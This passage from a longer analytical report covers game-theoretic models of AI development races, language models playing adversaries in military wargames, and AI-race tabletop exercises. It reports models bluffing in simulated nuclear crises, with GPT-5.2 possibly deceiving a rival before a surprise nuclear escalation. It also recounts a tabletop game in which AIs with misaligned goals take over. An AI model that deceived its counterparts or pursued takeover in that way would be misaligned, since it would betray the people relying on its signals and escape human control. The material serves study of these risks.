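which requires at least 8.7%. The following table shows a firm's expected value from each course at three levels of trust. The middle two columns assume that a rational rival stops on the agreed date. The last column assumes that it races until it has news of a stop.

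| Trust | Race forever against a racing rival | Stop on the agreed date | Race on until there is proof | Stop first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.18 | 1.20 | 1.39 | 0.87 |
| 12% | 1.18 | 1.85 | 1.69 | 1.04 |
| 30% | 1.18 | 3.52 | 2.46 | 1.49 |

When trust is 5%, neither firm stops. An agreement on a date fails because each firm would rather wait for proof, and stopping first is worse than racing. Fudenberg and Koh also rule out cleverer plans, such as stopping at random, by comparing stopping with waiting for news in every situation the firm might be in. Waiting is better by 0.44 if the rival is a committed racer, and although stopping may be better if the rival is rational, it is never better by enough to make up for that when trust is below both thresholds. A rational firm therefore never stops without news. News can come only from a firm that has stopped, so none ever arrives, and every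 equilibrium ends in disaster.

At 12%, two outcomes are possible, and the payoffs don't determine which one occurs. Rational firms can all stop on the agreed date, because each would rather join the other than wait for proof. They can also race forever, because a firm that expects its rival to keep racing won't stop first.

At 30%, endless racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium, because either would gain by stopping first. Some equilibria may still leave a chance that both race forever. Let *s* be the probability that a rational firm never stops unless its rival stops first. If *s* is large, the rival can be fairly confident, however late it is, that a firm still racing is rational and would follow if the rival stopped, so the rival is certain to stop. Both can race forever only if *s* is small for each of them, and the chance that they do is the product of these two small probabilities.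 If the odds that a rival is rational are ℓ, and stopping first becomes worthwhile at odds of ℓ\*, two rational firms race forever with a probability of at most (ℓ\*/ℓ)².

| Trust | Chance that two rational firms race forever | Chance that at least one firm is a committed racer |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | at most 24% | 91% |
| 50% | at most 4.4% | 75% |
| 80% | at most 0.3% | 36% |
| 90% | at most 0.05% | 19% |

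The last column, which follows from the assumption that the two firms' types are independent, shows that high trust removes little of the overall danger if firms are right to give each other a 50% chance of being rational. This is because a committed racer in this model eventually causes a disaster whatever its rival does.

The result matters more when the suspicion is exaggerated. Two firms that would both gladly stop can race to disaster because each thinks the other might be following a script that never stops. Neither firm discovers its mistake, because a rational firm in the low-trust zone behaves exactly like a committed racer.

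### How much suspicion is too much

The threshold is as low as 8.7% because the example's hazard is very high. At that threshold, a firm would have to be 91% sure that its rival was a committed racer before disaster became inevitable. The next table applies the paper's formulas to other values, keeping the average delay at 2, and gives the level of trust below which every equilibrium ends in disaster.

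| Hazard | Discount rate 0.1 | Discount rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9% | 19% |
| 0.60 | 38% | 64% |
| 0.51 | 50% | 95% |

(Fudenberg and Koh's stated assumptions require a discount rate above 0.25 for these growth rates, which their own example doesn't meet. The right-hand column does.)

In the bottom right cell, a suspicion of just over 5% is enough to rule out stopping. The hazard there barely exceeds 0.5, the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, so a firm loses almost nothing by racing on when its rival has stopped, and it will stop only if it is nearly certain that its rival will too. When the technology is more dangerous, firms need less trust to stop, because they lose more by waiting. Mutual suspicion is therefore most likely to keep firms racing when they see the danger as real but only slightly greater than the gain.

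### Why faster detection can hurt before it helps

Faster news that a rival has stopped makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival follows sooner. But it undermines an agreement to stop on the same date, because it also makes waiting for proof more attractive. A firm that waits spends less time racing after its rival has stopped.

The next table uses the original example's hazard of 1 and discount rate of 0.1, and shows two firms whose trust in each other is 8.3%.

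| Average delay | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first | What can happen at 8.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.9% | 30.1% | Rational firms stop together, or race forever |
| 2 | 8.7% | 17.4% | Only endless racing |
| 1 | 12.2% | 11.1% | Only endless racing |
| 0.5 | 18.5% | 7.9% | Endless racing is no longer certain |

Cutting the delay from 4 to 2 destroys the agreement, and nothing replaces it until the delay falls to about 0.56. Even at a delay of 0.5, the paper's bound allows up to a 90% probability that two rational firms race forever, and instant detection lowers that limit only to about 30%. Transparency doesn't replace trust in this example, because if trust is below about 4.7%, every equilibrium ends in disaster however short the delay.

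The possible harm from openness is a reason for care with the proposal to put evaluators inside AI companies, but hardly an argument against it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, in which nobody suspects the rival of being a committed racer, finds only benefits from openness. *Racing to Ruin* finds harm only over a limited range of trust, and only if the firms would otherwise have managed to stop together, which would first require them to agree on a date.

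Competition law may make it difficult for companies to coordinate a slowdown. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reported in September that an antitrust suit accused the four companies of doing so. Amodei had asked for antitrust waivers in his essay because of this legal obstacle. Altman replied that companies don't need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. In the model's terms, Altman's approach depends on firms being willing to act first.

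A law could set a common date and punish any company that kept racing after it, so that each firm would depend less on its rival's character. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), no new law had followed by the end of November, and Amodei argued that only a legal mandate could ensure that everyone complied. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objected that large companies could absorb the cost of such rules but start-ups could not. The models don't include start-ups, so they can't be used to settle that dispute.

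### More rivals, unequal rivals and temporary pauses

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms in both papers. The upper bound also holds for more firms, but they prove the results about trust only for two. Additional rivals would probably increase the danger, since one committed racer is enough to sustain it. If a firm believes each of four rivals has an independent 90% chance of being rational, the chance that all four are is only 66%. American companies' rivals also include Chinese developers, and Axios reports a fear among US companies and policymakers that slowing down alone would give China the lead.

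The firms also share the same profit function and the same estimate of the hazard. If their estimates differed, a firm that never stops could be acting rationally. In the example, a firm stops after its rival does because the hazard of 1 exceeds the 0.5 growth rate of its profits. A firm that sincerely estimated the hazard at 0.4 would never stop, even after its rival had. That would be rational given its estimate, but its rival couldn't tell it from a "crazy type". Industry leaders disagree about the danger, so a firm can easily justify suspecting that its rival will never stop. Promises of good faith wouldn't remove that suspicion, but better shared evidence about the hazard might.

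Another assumption is that the danger ends when the firms stop. Fudenberg and Koh sketch a version in which the technology already built leaves a permanent background risk. Stopping then only prevents the risk from rising further, so a severe but constant risk can't end the race. Raising the background risk prolongs the race, because firms with a poor chance of surviving have less future to protect.

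So far, events have differed most from the assumption that stopping is final. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic was postponing the pre-training of its next flagship model, the main stage in building it, by at least six weeks. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), smaller-scale research continued, and the company would extend the delay if it was dissatisfied with its progress on security in January. OpenAI had earlier resumed training GPT-6 Astra after a pause of a little over two weeks.

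Fudenberg and Koh expect that allowing firms to resume would break the proof of the upper bound, since stopping would no longer guarantee that the rival will stop for good. A threat to resume could keep a race going past the bound, but it could also hold firms to an earlier and safer stop, as retaliation does in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Allowing firms to resume would also make news of a stop much less informative. In *Racing to Ruin*, learning that a rival has stopped proves that it isn't a committed racer. A six-week delay can't prove this, because a committed racer might also pause to repair a fault and then carry on.

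## Automated opponents in military wargames

In a military wargame, teams play the opposing sides of an imagined conflict. American and NATO organisers usually call their own side Blue and the adversary Red. The red team chooses moves that the real adversary might make, and a good one finds weaknesses that Blue's planners have missed. CIMSEC's *Seven Reflections of a Red Commander*, a first-person account of playing the adversary in American wargames, describes how Red concentrated its missiles on Blue's amphibious assault ships because they could land troops on an open beach. The transports carrying the army couldn't unload on a beach, so they then needed a working port.

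A scripted Red would have attacked those ships only if its designer had thought of the attack beforehand. Organisers still sometimes fix Red's moves, or the rules that produce them, for reasons given in *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games* (Davis, Bankes and Kahan, 1986). Few specialists are available to play a foreign leadership, and human teams vary in skill. Red also has to behave consistently if the aim is to see how Blue copes with one kind of behaviour.

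### Sam and Ivan

Davis and his co-authors worked at RAND, whose Strategy Assessment Center spent much of the 1980s building an automated wargame of a US-Soviet war for the US Department of Defense. Davis and Winnefeld describe the aim in *The RAND Strategy Assessment Center* (1983) as combining the best features of wargaming and mathematical modelling. The system could automate any or all of the players (Bennett and Davis, *The Role of Automated War Gaming in Strategic Analysis*, 1984), so an analyst could play Blue against a program or simulate a world war with programs playing both sides.

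The Red Agent made decisions for the Soviet Union and its allies, the Blue Agent for the United States and NATO, and the Green Agent for other countries. A fourth program, the Force Agent, calculated the results of combat and tracked simulated time. The Red and Blue Agents each had a model of the national leadership at the top. The researchers called the Soviet versions "Ivans" and the American ones "Sams". The leadership model chose a war plan, and models of the military commands carried it out and adjusted it within limits. In a 1982 note, RAND researchers had called the more detailed plans "branched scripts".

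An Ivan consisted of a large number of if-then rules. Under one of them, for example, if NATO began to mobilise, Ivan took this as warning of a conventional war in Europe. The rules led it through a fixed sequence:

1. Assess the situation, including the prospects and the risks.
2. Update its assumptions about the opponent and other countries, and project what will happen next.
3. Decide how far to escalate, then choose objectives and a war plan.
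4. Test the plan in a simulation based on Ivan's own beliefs, which may be wrong.
5. Carry out the plan if it passes. If it fails, try the next plan on a ranked list.

In an example from Davis and colleagues, an Ivan that prefers small steps has invaded Iran and run into a token American force. It first tests a plan for a quick conventional victory in the region. If every simulation predicts failure, it ends the war and keeps what it has gained, without considering nuclear weapons or an attack in Europe. The writer of a bolder Ivan could make escalation the next option.

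Ivan was far more elaborate than tit-for-tat, but it was still a scripted adversary. Like DOWNING in Axelrod's tournament, it revised its view of the opponent during play. But it chose the first plan that passed the test, from a list whose order a person had set in advance, whereas DOWNING looked for the plan with the highest expected score.

### Several versions of the same enemy

Nobody knew how Soviet leaders would behave in a war with the United States, because the two countries had never fought and had been through very few direct crises. RAND's researchers therefore planned a range of Ivans and Sams instead of a single best estimate of each.

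Each Ivan began as a short essay on its character. The report prints the one for "Ivan K", who is somewhat aggressive and inclined to take risks but strongly averse to nuclear war. He takes opportunities to expand in Southwest Asia, though he might settle for northern Iran if the Americans left the region. He doesn't want a war in Europe. But if he believed general nuclear war was inevitable, he would be willing to fight one. His American counterpart, "Sam 5", sees nuclear weapons as a way to prevent wars, not fight them. Sam 5 might use a few to show resolve, but would consider his strategy a failure if a wider nuclear war followed.

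The writer then turned the essay into a checklist. Kahan, Schwabe and Davis (1985), in *Characterizing the Temperaments of Red and Blue Agents*, call the completed list a temperament. These are some of its entries:

| Attribute | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Attitude to risk | Risk-averse, pragmatic, risk-taking |
| Expansionism | Status quo, conservative, opportunistic, adventurous |
| Flexibility of perceptions | Rigid, conservative, Bayesian, ahistorical |
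| Flexibility of objectives | Flexible, limit-setting, resolute |

The flexibility of an Ivan's perceptions determines whether American actions can change its view of the United States. A rigid Ivan keeps its original view whatever the evidence, so if that view is hostile, American restraint will not reassure it. An ahistorical Ivan forgets the past and adopts whatever view best explains the latest American move, much as tit-for-tat responds only to the last round. A Bayesian Ivan adjusts its view gradually as evidence comes in. This attribute stays the same throughout the game, although under extreme stress most versions would become more rigid and assume the worst.

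Many of the attributes also have a priority from 1 to 5, which settles conflicts between them. For example, if an enemy is about to overrun an ally, a Sam's commitment to its allies may call for nuclear weapons while its nuclear policy forbids using them first. If the two priorities differ by at least two points, the higher one wins. If both are 5, the attribute that calls for inaction wins, because Kahan and colleagues assume that leaders find it easier to leave things as they are.

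In 1986 this scheme was still mostly a plan. The rule-writers used temperaments to keep each character clearly in mind, but the programs did not yet read the attributes directly.

### Judging an enemy nobody has fought

RAND's researchers had no record of superpower wars to check Ivan against, so they proposed other tests. A good model should usually perform as well as an experienced human team and consider the factors that former policymakers thought important. Reviewers should find its decision-making reasonably realistic, and it should help analysts see where they disagree. Davis and colleagues claimed that their prototypes passed all these tests except the comparison with human teams. They based this claim on demonstrations and small discussion games, and described their conclusions as unashamedly subjective. By April 1986 nobody had used the leadership models in an applied study.

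Expert reviewers disagreed sharply about how realistic Ivan K was. One dismissed him as a "mealy-mouthed, middle-of-the-roadish Ivan" unlike any Soviet leader the United States would meet in a crisis. Others found him very realistic. Davis and colleagues concluded that the field had specialists but no real experts, which was another argument for having several Ivans.

In *Some Lessons Learned from Building Red Agents*, Davis (1989) varied Red's strategy in a simulated war in central Europe and found that the choice of strategy was critical to the analysis. Most combat simulations hid that choice in what he called "script-like databases", where few users would think to question it. In *Simple Culture-Informed Models of the Adversary* (2016), he looked back over three decades of such models and observed that best estimates of how adversaries think had often been wrong. An organiser who can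 run only one Red will naturally choose the best estimate, but running several at least shows whether Blue's plan depends on that estimate being right.

### A crisis with China's moves written in advance

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso et al., 2024) describes a wargame with a simpler kind of script. The 214 players had backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence or academic research. They worked in 48 teams, playing senior American officials who advise the president during a fictional crisis in 2026. In the scenario, small Chinese militia vessels were harassing an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait, and one had fired light weapons at a helicopter.

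The game had two moves. In the first, each team recommended when the ships should be allowed to fire and whether to switch on a new AI-enabled defence system. The president then used the system regardless of the team's advice. In the second move, the team learned that the system had opened fire on the militia and caused many casualties, and had to plan a response.

The researchers wrote all of China's conduct beforehand. It varied only in the second move, when each team received one of two versions at random:

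- In the revisionist version, China declares the seas around Taiwan to be its internal waters and claims control of the island's airspace. American intelligence reports a secret speech in which Xi Jinping says the time is ripe for reunification.
- In the status quo version, China condemns the United States and announces live-fire exercises but calls for calm. Its militia and coast guard vessels withdraw from the area around the carrier group.

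The researchers randomly assigned each team a version of China, so they could measure the effect of China's posture. It changed the human teams' choices. The researchers also varied the accuracy of the defence system and the training of its crew, but neither had a detectable effect on those choices.

The drawback of this control was that China never responded to the players. It behaved the same way in the second move whether a team had ordered its ships to hold fire or to shoot, and the game ended before it could respond to the team's second decision. In the race models' terms, both versions of China were unconditional scripts. The experiment shows how people react to a hostile or restrained rival, but not whether their own restraint would have made the rival less hostile.

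### Where the models differed from the experts

Three OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, then played the same game, also on the American side. All three are now several generations old. In each game, one model wrote a discussion between six officials and then stated the team's decision. Each model played 80 games in each set-up.

The next table compares the models with the human teams. The second column shows how many of the 21 actions each model chose about as often as people did, meaning that the difference was not statistically significant. The last two columns give the probability of aggressive action in the second move, depending on what the team did in the first.

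| Players | Actions matching people | Aggressive after aggression | Aggressive after de-escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 100% | 86% |

GPT-3.5, the oldest model, resembled people on the largest number of actions, but this count treats all actions as equally important. GPT-3.5 was also more willing than the other two models to fire at the Chinese vessels. It fired more often when given the president's instructions, which asked officials to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order.

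All three models chose "hold fire unless fired upon" more often than people did. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely than people to let the defence system pick targets, provided that a human decided whether to shoot. In the second move, all three models chose to increase weapons production more often than people did.

The models were not consistently more aggressive than the experts. When the models wrote out a discussion before deciding, the overall aggressiveness of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rose towards the human level, while GPT-4o's rose above it. The measure is also crude. In the second move, only diplomacy and economic incentives counted as de-escalation, while gathering foreign intelligence and preserving the status quo counted as aggression. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that the classification is subjective and use it only to compare players with one another.

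The simulated discussions were poor, with officials making short statements in turn and rarely disagreeing, even when the prompt asked them to. Describing the whole team as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change any model's choices. In the AI race game, however, personas strongly affected how newer models played. The older models may have been less responsive to personas, or a description may have less effect when one model has to imitate six people at once.

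### A language model as Russia

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports the results of a wargame that the National Security Institute at George Mason University, in Virginia, ran in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries played the alliance. A language model, which Wolfe calls ChatGPT 4.0, played the Red side, Russia.

The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform, escorted by warships, anchored near Svalbard in waters where Norway has exclusive economic rights. The game had five turns, counting the opening moves. Wolfe says in one place that the turns covered about a day in total, and in another that they covered about a day each. The NATO players had 30 minutes per turn to agree on a response by majority. If they failed, the alliance did nothing that turn, although individual countries could still act. A gamemaster checked the model's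 decisions for obvious errors but did not rewrite them.

The designers wrote a prompt listing what the model should weigh when choosing Russia's moves, rather than scripting the moves themselves. It gave numerical weights to Russian institutions, the largest to Vladimir Putin's regime and others to bodies such as the defence ministry, the foreign ministry and two intelligence services. The weights could shift during the game. If NATO used force, for example, the defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1. An escalation penalty averaged three risks: NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. Each turn, the model had to balance these factors and produce one national decision, which could combine several kinds of action.

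When Norway tried to board and inspect the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships to block the way and protested to the UN Security Council. It also banned exports of Arctic crude oil, released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression, and began deniable underwater operations. The NATO players split between those who wanted to keep pressing and those who feared losing the argument in public.

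The players and four outside specialists on Russia then judged the model's performance. They recognised as typically Russian its mixture of legal claims, deniable operations and military pressure, always kept below the level of open war. They found the decision-maker's character much less convincing. The table lists the main gaps and Wolfe's explanations for them.

| What was missing | Likely cause |
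|---|---|
| Volatility, such as sudden and disproportionate escalation | The penalty rewarded caution, and language models tend towards reasoned, consensus-like answers |
| Leadership psychology | Putin's regime had the largest weight, but the prompt didn't describe his temperament or appetite for risk |
| A clear purpose | The designers gave the model no overall objective for the game |
| Delays, corruption and poor communication | The designers assumed that the model would supply these itself |

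Playing Russia, the model never made a direct nuclear threat or privately pressured another head of state. It also lacked purpose. For example, it proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment, which was plausible but didn't seem to lead to anything. It made factual mistakes as well. It offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas that Russia doesn't sell there, and it based a "Scientific Safety Zone" on a maritime safety treaty that doesn't provide for such zones, as the Latvian attaché pointed out.

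### Pressure that seemed predetermined

Some participants felt that Russia kept up the pressure whatever NATO did, as if its moves had been set in advance. According to Wolfe, this was because adjustments of 0.1 to the weights were too small to change the model's behaviour much. If that is right, a scoring rule can work like a loose script. The model was free to choose any move, but it chose steady pressure short of war because the prompt rewarded it.

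The evidence on this is mixed, because Wolfe also reports that the model shifted its pressure between military, economic and legal measures in response to NATO's actions. One game can't show whether the model was adapting, since the players saw only Russia's replies to the moves NATO actually made. The organisers could easily test this by giving the model the same position many times with different NATO moves. If it responded in much the same way to conciliatory and aggressive moves, it would be close to an unconditional script, regardless of any instructions in the prompt about adapting.

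The exercise also had no comparison group, as neither a human red team nor a scripted one played Russia in the same crisis. Wolfe judges that the model created the kind of difficult choices a human red team would have produced, but he did so without a human team's moves to compare. In a stronger test, specialists would rate the written moves of a language model, a human team and a simple script without knowing which was which. Including the script matters because specialists might also find a fixed sequence of familiar Russian tactics realistic.

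Even a blind test would measure only whether Red behaved as experts expect. Wolfe suggests adding a profile of the leader, sensitivity to humiliation and larger swings in willingness to take risks. The specialists who asked for these changes would probably rate the revised model higher. But if they overestimate how volatile Russian leaders are, the model would have the same error. RAND's answer to this problem was to build several Ivans. This would be much easier with a language model than it was with thousands of hand-written rules, since each version needs only a new prompt.

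### Two language models in a nuclear crisis

Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who also ran the prisoner's dilemma tournaments with Alloui-Cros, removed the human players. In the simulations he reports in *AI Arms and Influence*, language models lead both rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

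Both leaders move at the same time. In each turn, a model assesses the situation, predicts its rival's action, and then chooses both a public signal of what it intends and the action it will take. The two need not match, so a model can bluff. The actions form a ladder of 30 steps, from complete surrender (−95) through "return to start line" (0) to all-out nuclear war (1,000). The models see only the descriptions, not the numbers. Occasionally an accident replaces the chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side that had the accident knows it was unintended.

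Twelve games had a deadline and nine did not. The table leaves out games between copies of the same model when counting wins.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games reaching tactical nuclear use | Games reaching all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 7% |

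Both sides made nuclear signals (alerts, threats and posturing, not the use of nuclear weapons) in 95% of games. All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a lesser nuclear action.

The models used their signals strategically. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time. In the middle range, which includes the first nuclear steps, they went further than its signals 70% of the time. GPT-5.2 usually signalled restraint and then acted with restraint, which its rivals learned to exploit in games without a deadline.

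GPT-5.2's reputation for restraint became an advantage when games had a deadline. In one game against Gemini, it was restrained for 18 turns, and in the last of those turns it did much less than it had threatened. Gemini noted this habit of not following through and predicted a conventional mobilisation. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which an accident then turned into all-out war. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 had planned the deception or simply changed its behaviour as time ran out.

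A designer could script the same surprise, but would have to think of it and choose when it happens. The adaptive opponents in Payne's study produced it without being told to, and the rival's written forecast shows why it worked.

No model chose any of the ladder's eight concessions, which ranged from a minor one to surrender, in any game. The mildest action they took was to return to the start line, which made up 6.9% of choices. Threats rarely made a rival back down. After a nuclear-level action, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time.

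Several features of the design make the differences between the models less certain. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the story, and each win rate is based on four to eight games. The models also played assigned leaders, one of whom the briefing described as unpredictable. This may explain some of the erratic behaviour that Payne attributes to Gemini's personality. According to his footnote, one of the remarks he quotes to illustrate Gemini's preference for unpredictability came from Claude playing that leader.

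### What a simulated leader is evidence of

When ChatGPT played Russia in the Arctic wargame, it never made a direct nuclear threat, while every one of Payne's games included nuclear signalling. The two studies used different models and different instructions. The Arctic prompt penalised escalation, whereas Payne's gave the models many nuclear options in a contest that one side had to win. Neither result is a reliable guide to what a real government would do.

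An article on War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy website, responds to Payne's study and goes further, arguing that language models playing wargames provide data about language models. That is a fair objection to using his results to forecast how human leaders would handle a nuclear crisis. It matters less for his other purpose, learning how models reason about conflict before governments rely on their advice.

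The objection is also weaker when people play the other side. In the Arctic exercise, real NATO officers disagreed over how to answer an invented legal claim. Their disagreements are evidence about the alliance even if Russia would never have made that claim. For that purpose, Red only has to pose a problem that an adversary could pose, which is much easier than predicting what Russia would do.

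## Tabletop exercises on the AI race with a rival's attitude set in advance

In a tabletop exercise, people play governments and companies in an imagined future, usually for a few hours. Most organisers let the players decide what their side wants. An organiser can also assign a player a disposition, such as a determination to avoid an AI catastrophe at almost any cost, but leave the player free to bargain, bluff and change plans. A more restrictive option is to write the rival's moves into the scenario, as with some red teams in military games. Exercises about the AI race have used all three approaches.

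### How Intelligence Rising works

Intelligence Rising leaves every team free to choose its aims and moves. Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) conceived it after a three-person role play about AI ended badly in 2017, according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*. Normally, two teams play states and two play technology companies. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes a version with the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent. More recent games have included OpenAI and DeepSeek.

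Each round represents two years and takes about half an hour. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the slides that introduce players to the game, and the published descriptions give this sequence:

1. The teams negotiate, together or in private.
2. Each team chooses two actions without knowing what the others have chosen. At least one action must be public. A team might use military power, diplomacy, cyber operations or money.
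3. Each team assigns all its AI researchers to basic research or to new products and capabilities.
4. The facilitator resolves the moves, usually with six-sided dice on which a 5 or 6 is a success, and tells the teams what has happened to the world.

In the 2020 version, a research project got one die per unit of talent assigned to it. If one successful die is enough, a project with one unit has a 33% chance of succeeding and a project with four has an 80% chance, so teams have good reason to poach each other's researchers.

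A team wins by safely developing a transformative technology, or by holding a three-point lead in military, diplomatic, cyber or financial strength for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if someone develops a transformative technology without enough safety work. A lasting pause can keep all the teams from losing, but it doesn't count as a win for anyone.

### What the facilitator decides

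Players can propose almost any action, so the facilitator has to judge what is possible and what follows from it, such as whether a government can nationalise a company that resists or whether a newly built system is safe. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* that the three facilitators answered such questions somewhat differently.

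The facilitator plays none of the four teams but speaks for everyone else, including voters, legislatures and the companies that nobody is playing. In one online game, which its players later described, the United States and China agreed to stop Alphabet and Tencent from advancing AI capabilities and to make safety research public. The players expected this to freeze the race. The facilitator then explained that other companies, such as Sony and OpenAI, would carry on. Alphabet and Tencent tried to persuade them to stop, but some continued.

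For the players, those companies behaved much like Always Unsafe developers. They made the agreement less valuable, and Alphabet's player later said that one reason for wanting to reach transformative AI first was the fear that one of those companies would. The same players might have kept to the agreement if the facilitator had let the other companies join it.

The agreement collapsed. China had been building up its cyber power, partly in secret, and was close to winning. The US team agreed to ignore Alphabet's work on cyber weapons. Alphabet openly began work on AGI instead, and China attacked the company's headquarters. The United States retaliated with nuclear weapons, but a Chinese-led coalition prevailed and safely deployed its own transformative AI.

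Both the rules and the rivalry contributed to the breakdown. Alphabet's player had wanted to do the research in secret but hadn't understood how secret actions worked. The US player regretted giving up on cooperation so easily, and noticed that the game could end only with one side winning or everyone losing.

### What the facilitators found in 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew their findings from 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, that the three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. The technology firms generally raced each other and stressed safety to governments while often neglecting it internally, as Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reported from an earlier version of the study. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. International agreements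 came up repeatedly, as did challenges to their robustness.

Avin and colleagues had seen similar patterns in the first games with a structured research system. In almost all of them, players kept putting every resource they could spare into more advanced technology, even after earlier advances had proved risky. Cooperation on safety was often necessary for a good outcome. It was easier to establish if it began early, if players were already inclined towards it, or if they saw a common threat, such as an unsafe system nearing completion.

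In this kind of game, a facilitator can compare what a firm tells governments with what it does in private, which outsiders can seldom do with real companies. But the rules allow each team one secret action per turn, which makes double-dealing easy and may partly explain the finding about firms. The tendency to race may also come partly from the victory conditions, which reward getting ahead.

### Why recollections are weaker evidence than a comparison

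The facilitators' recollections are a reasonable source of hypotheses about AI races but much weaker evidence of what causes racing, because nobody varied one feature of the game while keeping the rest the same. Players, facilitators, negotiations and dice rolls all differed from game to game. Lamparth and colleagues, by contrast, randomly assigned which version of China each team faced in their crisis game.

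The three facilitators also helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions and co-wrote the study. A facilitator who expects companies to race may judge an attempt to cheat more plausible than an attempt to monitor an agreement, and may later remember that the agreement failed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues warn that the facilitators' expectations pushed the stories in particular directions, both openly and unintentionally.

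Facilitators were supposed to fill in a form after each of the 43 games, describing the main events and rating how prominent eleven themes had been, but they did so for only 17. They also wrote reports to clients for about a quarter of the games. Because the written record is incomplete, memorable games, such as one that ended in a nuclear strike, may have more influence on the findings than uneventful ones.

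The study took some precautions. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not facilitated any games, gave each facilitator a summary of their own forms. The facilitators then listed their answers to three research questions separately before grouping them. This reduced the chance that one person's memory would dominate, but the three accounts were still not independent because the facilitators had been exchanging lessons for years.

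The players were not typical of the people they represented either. Most groups came through word of mouth, and five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. At least 39 games included someone who worked in AI development or governance or was training to do so. Of the 35 games that were not fully remote, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China. Avin and colleagues noticed that many players had some idea of what an American president cares about, but not of what matters to a technology chief executive or the head of an AI laboratory.

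There is still a case for letting people play the rival instead of scripting its moves in advance. Avin and colleagues cite research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong in which both experts and novices predicted the decisions in real conflicts very badly when they only imagined themselves in another person's position. Groups that acted out the conflicts did much better. The researchers could check these predictions against known outcomes, but nobody can yet do that for a race to transformative AI.

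### A fixed attitude with free moves

Ross Gruetzemacher told Axios that race conditions in Intelligence Rising were very sensitive to changes of power in the United States. An organiser could examine this by setting the American leadership's attitude before play begins. Some of the AI Futures tabletop exercises about the approach of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) do something like this.

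One participant has described two of these games. In the first, called "Plan A", the American leadership was more competent and much more worried about AI than the participant expected the real leadership to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible. The human side paused successfully and won easily.

In the second, "Optimal China", China had the worried and competent leadership, which considered both an existential catastrophe and American dominance of AI unacceptable. The players for the American government, the AI companies, Europe and the safety community behaved roughly as they expected their real counterparts to. Another player represented the AIs and drew their goals from a set that included aligned goals, misaligned ones and mixtures of the two. This time the AIs won easily.

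The participant attributes this to China having less leverage, since the United States had more computing power and international influence. When the United States proposed a pause, China had good reason to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future, because it would probably lose the race otherwise. When China proposed one, the United States could refuse and expect to win, though with some risk that AI would take over. China couldn't even persuade economic partners such as Brazil to support its proposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

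### Why the leader's caution counts for more

A simple bargaining calculation, with numbers invented for this report, shows how the same attitude can have different effects depending on which country's player holds it. Suppose a future without an AI takeover is worth 100 points. If the two countries race and no takeover happens, the United States has an 80% chance of getting all 100 points and China has a 20% chance. If they agree to pause, they avoid the risk of takeover and divide the points between them.

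Each country will refuse a share smaller than the score it expects from racing. For example, if the United States puts the risk of takeover at 5%, it expects 0.8 × 0.95 × 100 = 76 points from racing. In the table, cautious countries put the risk at 40% and others at 5%.

| Who is cautious | Least the US will accept | Least China will accept | Points left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76 | 19 | 5 |
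| United States | 48 | 19 | 33 |
| China | 76 | 12 | 12 |

Caution lowers the minimum that either country would accept in a deal. It lowers the leader's minimum by 28 points and China's by only 7, because the leader expects more from racing.

China's other aim in the second game, avoiding American dominance, makes a deal even harder. Suppose China won't accept less than 30 points under any circumstances. A cautious United States could still reach an agreement, with 22 points to spare. If only China is cautious, the two countries' minimum demands add up to 106 points, so no division will satisfy both. An agreement becomes possible once the United States estimates the risk of takeover at 12.5% or more. In this example, a cautious China might therefore gain more from convincing the Americans of the danger than from bargaining harder.

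If the American leadership won't slow down no matter what China offers, it is a committed racer from China's point of view. The participant thought that China would be in a difficult position even if it led on safety and put all its resources into closing the gap in computing power, because it would have nothing to offer an unyielding United States.

### Two games and one witness

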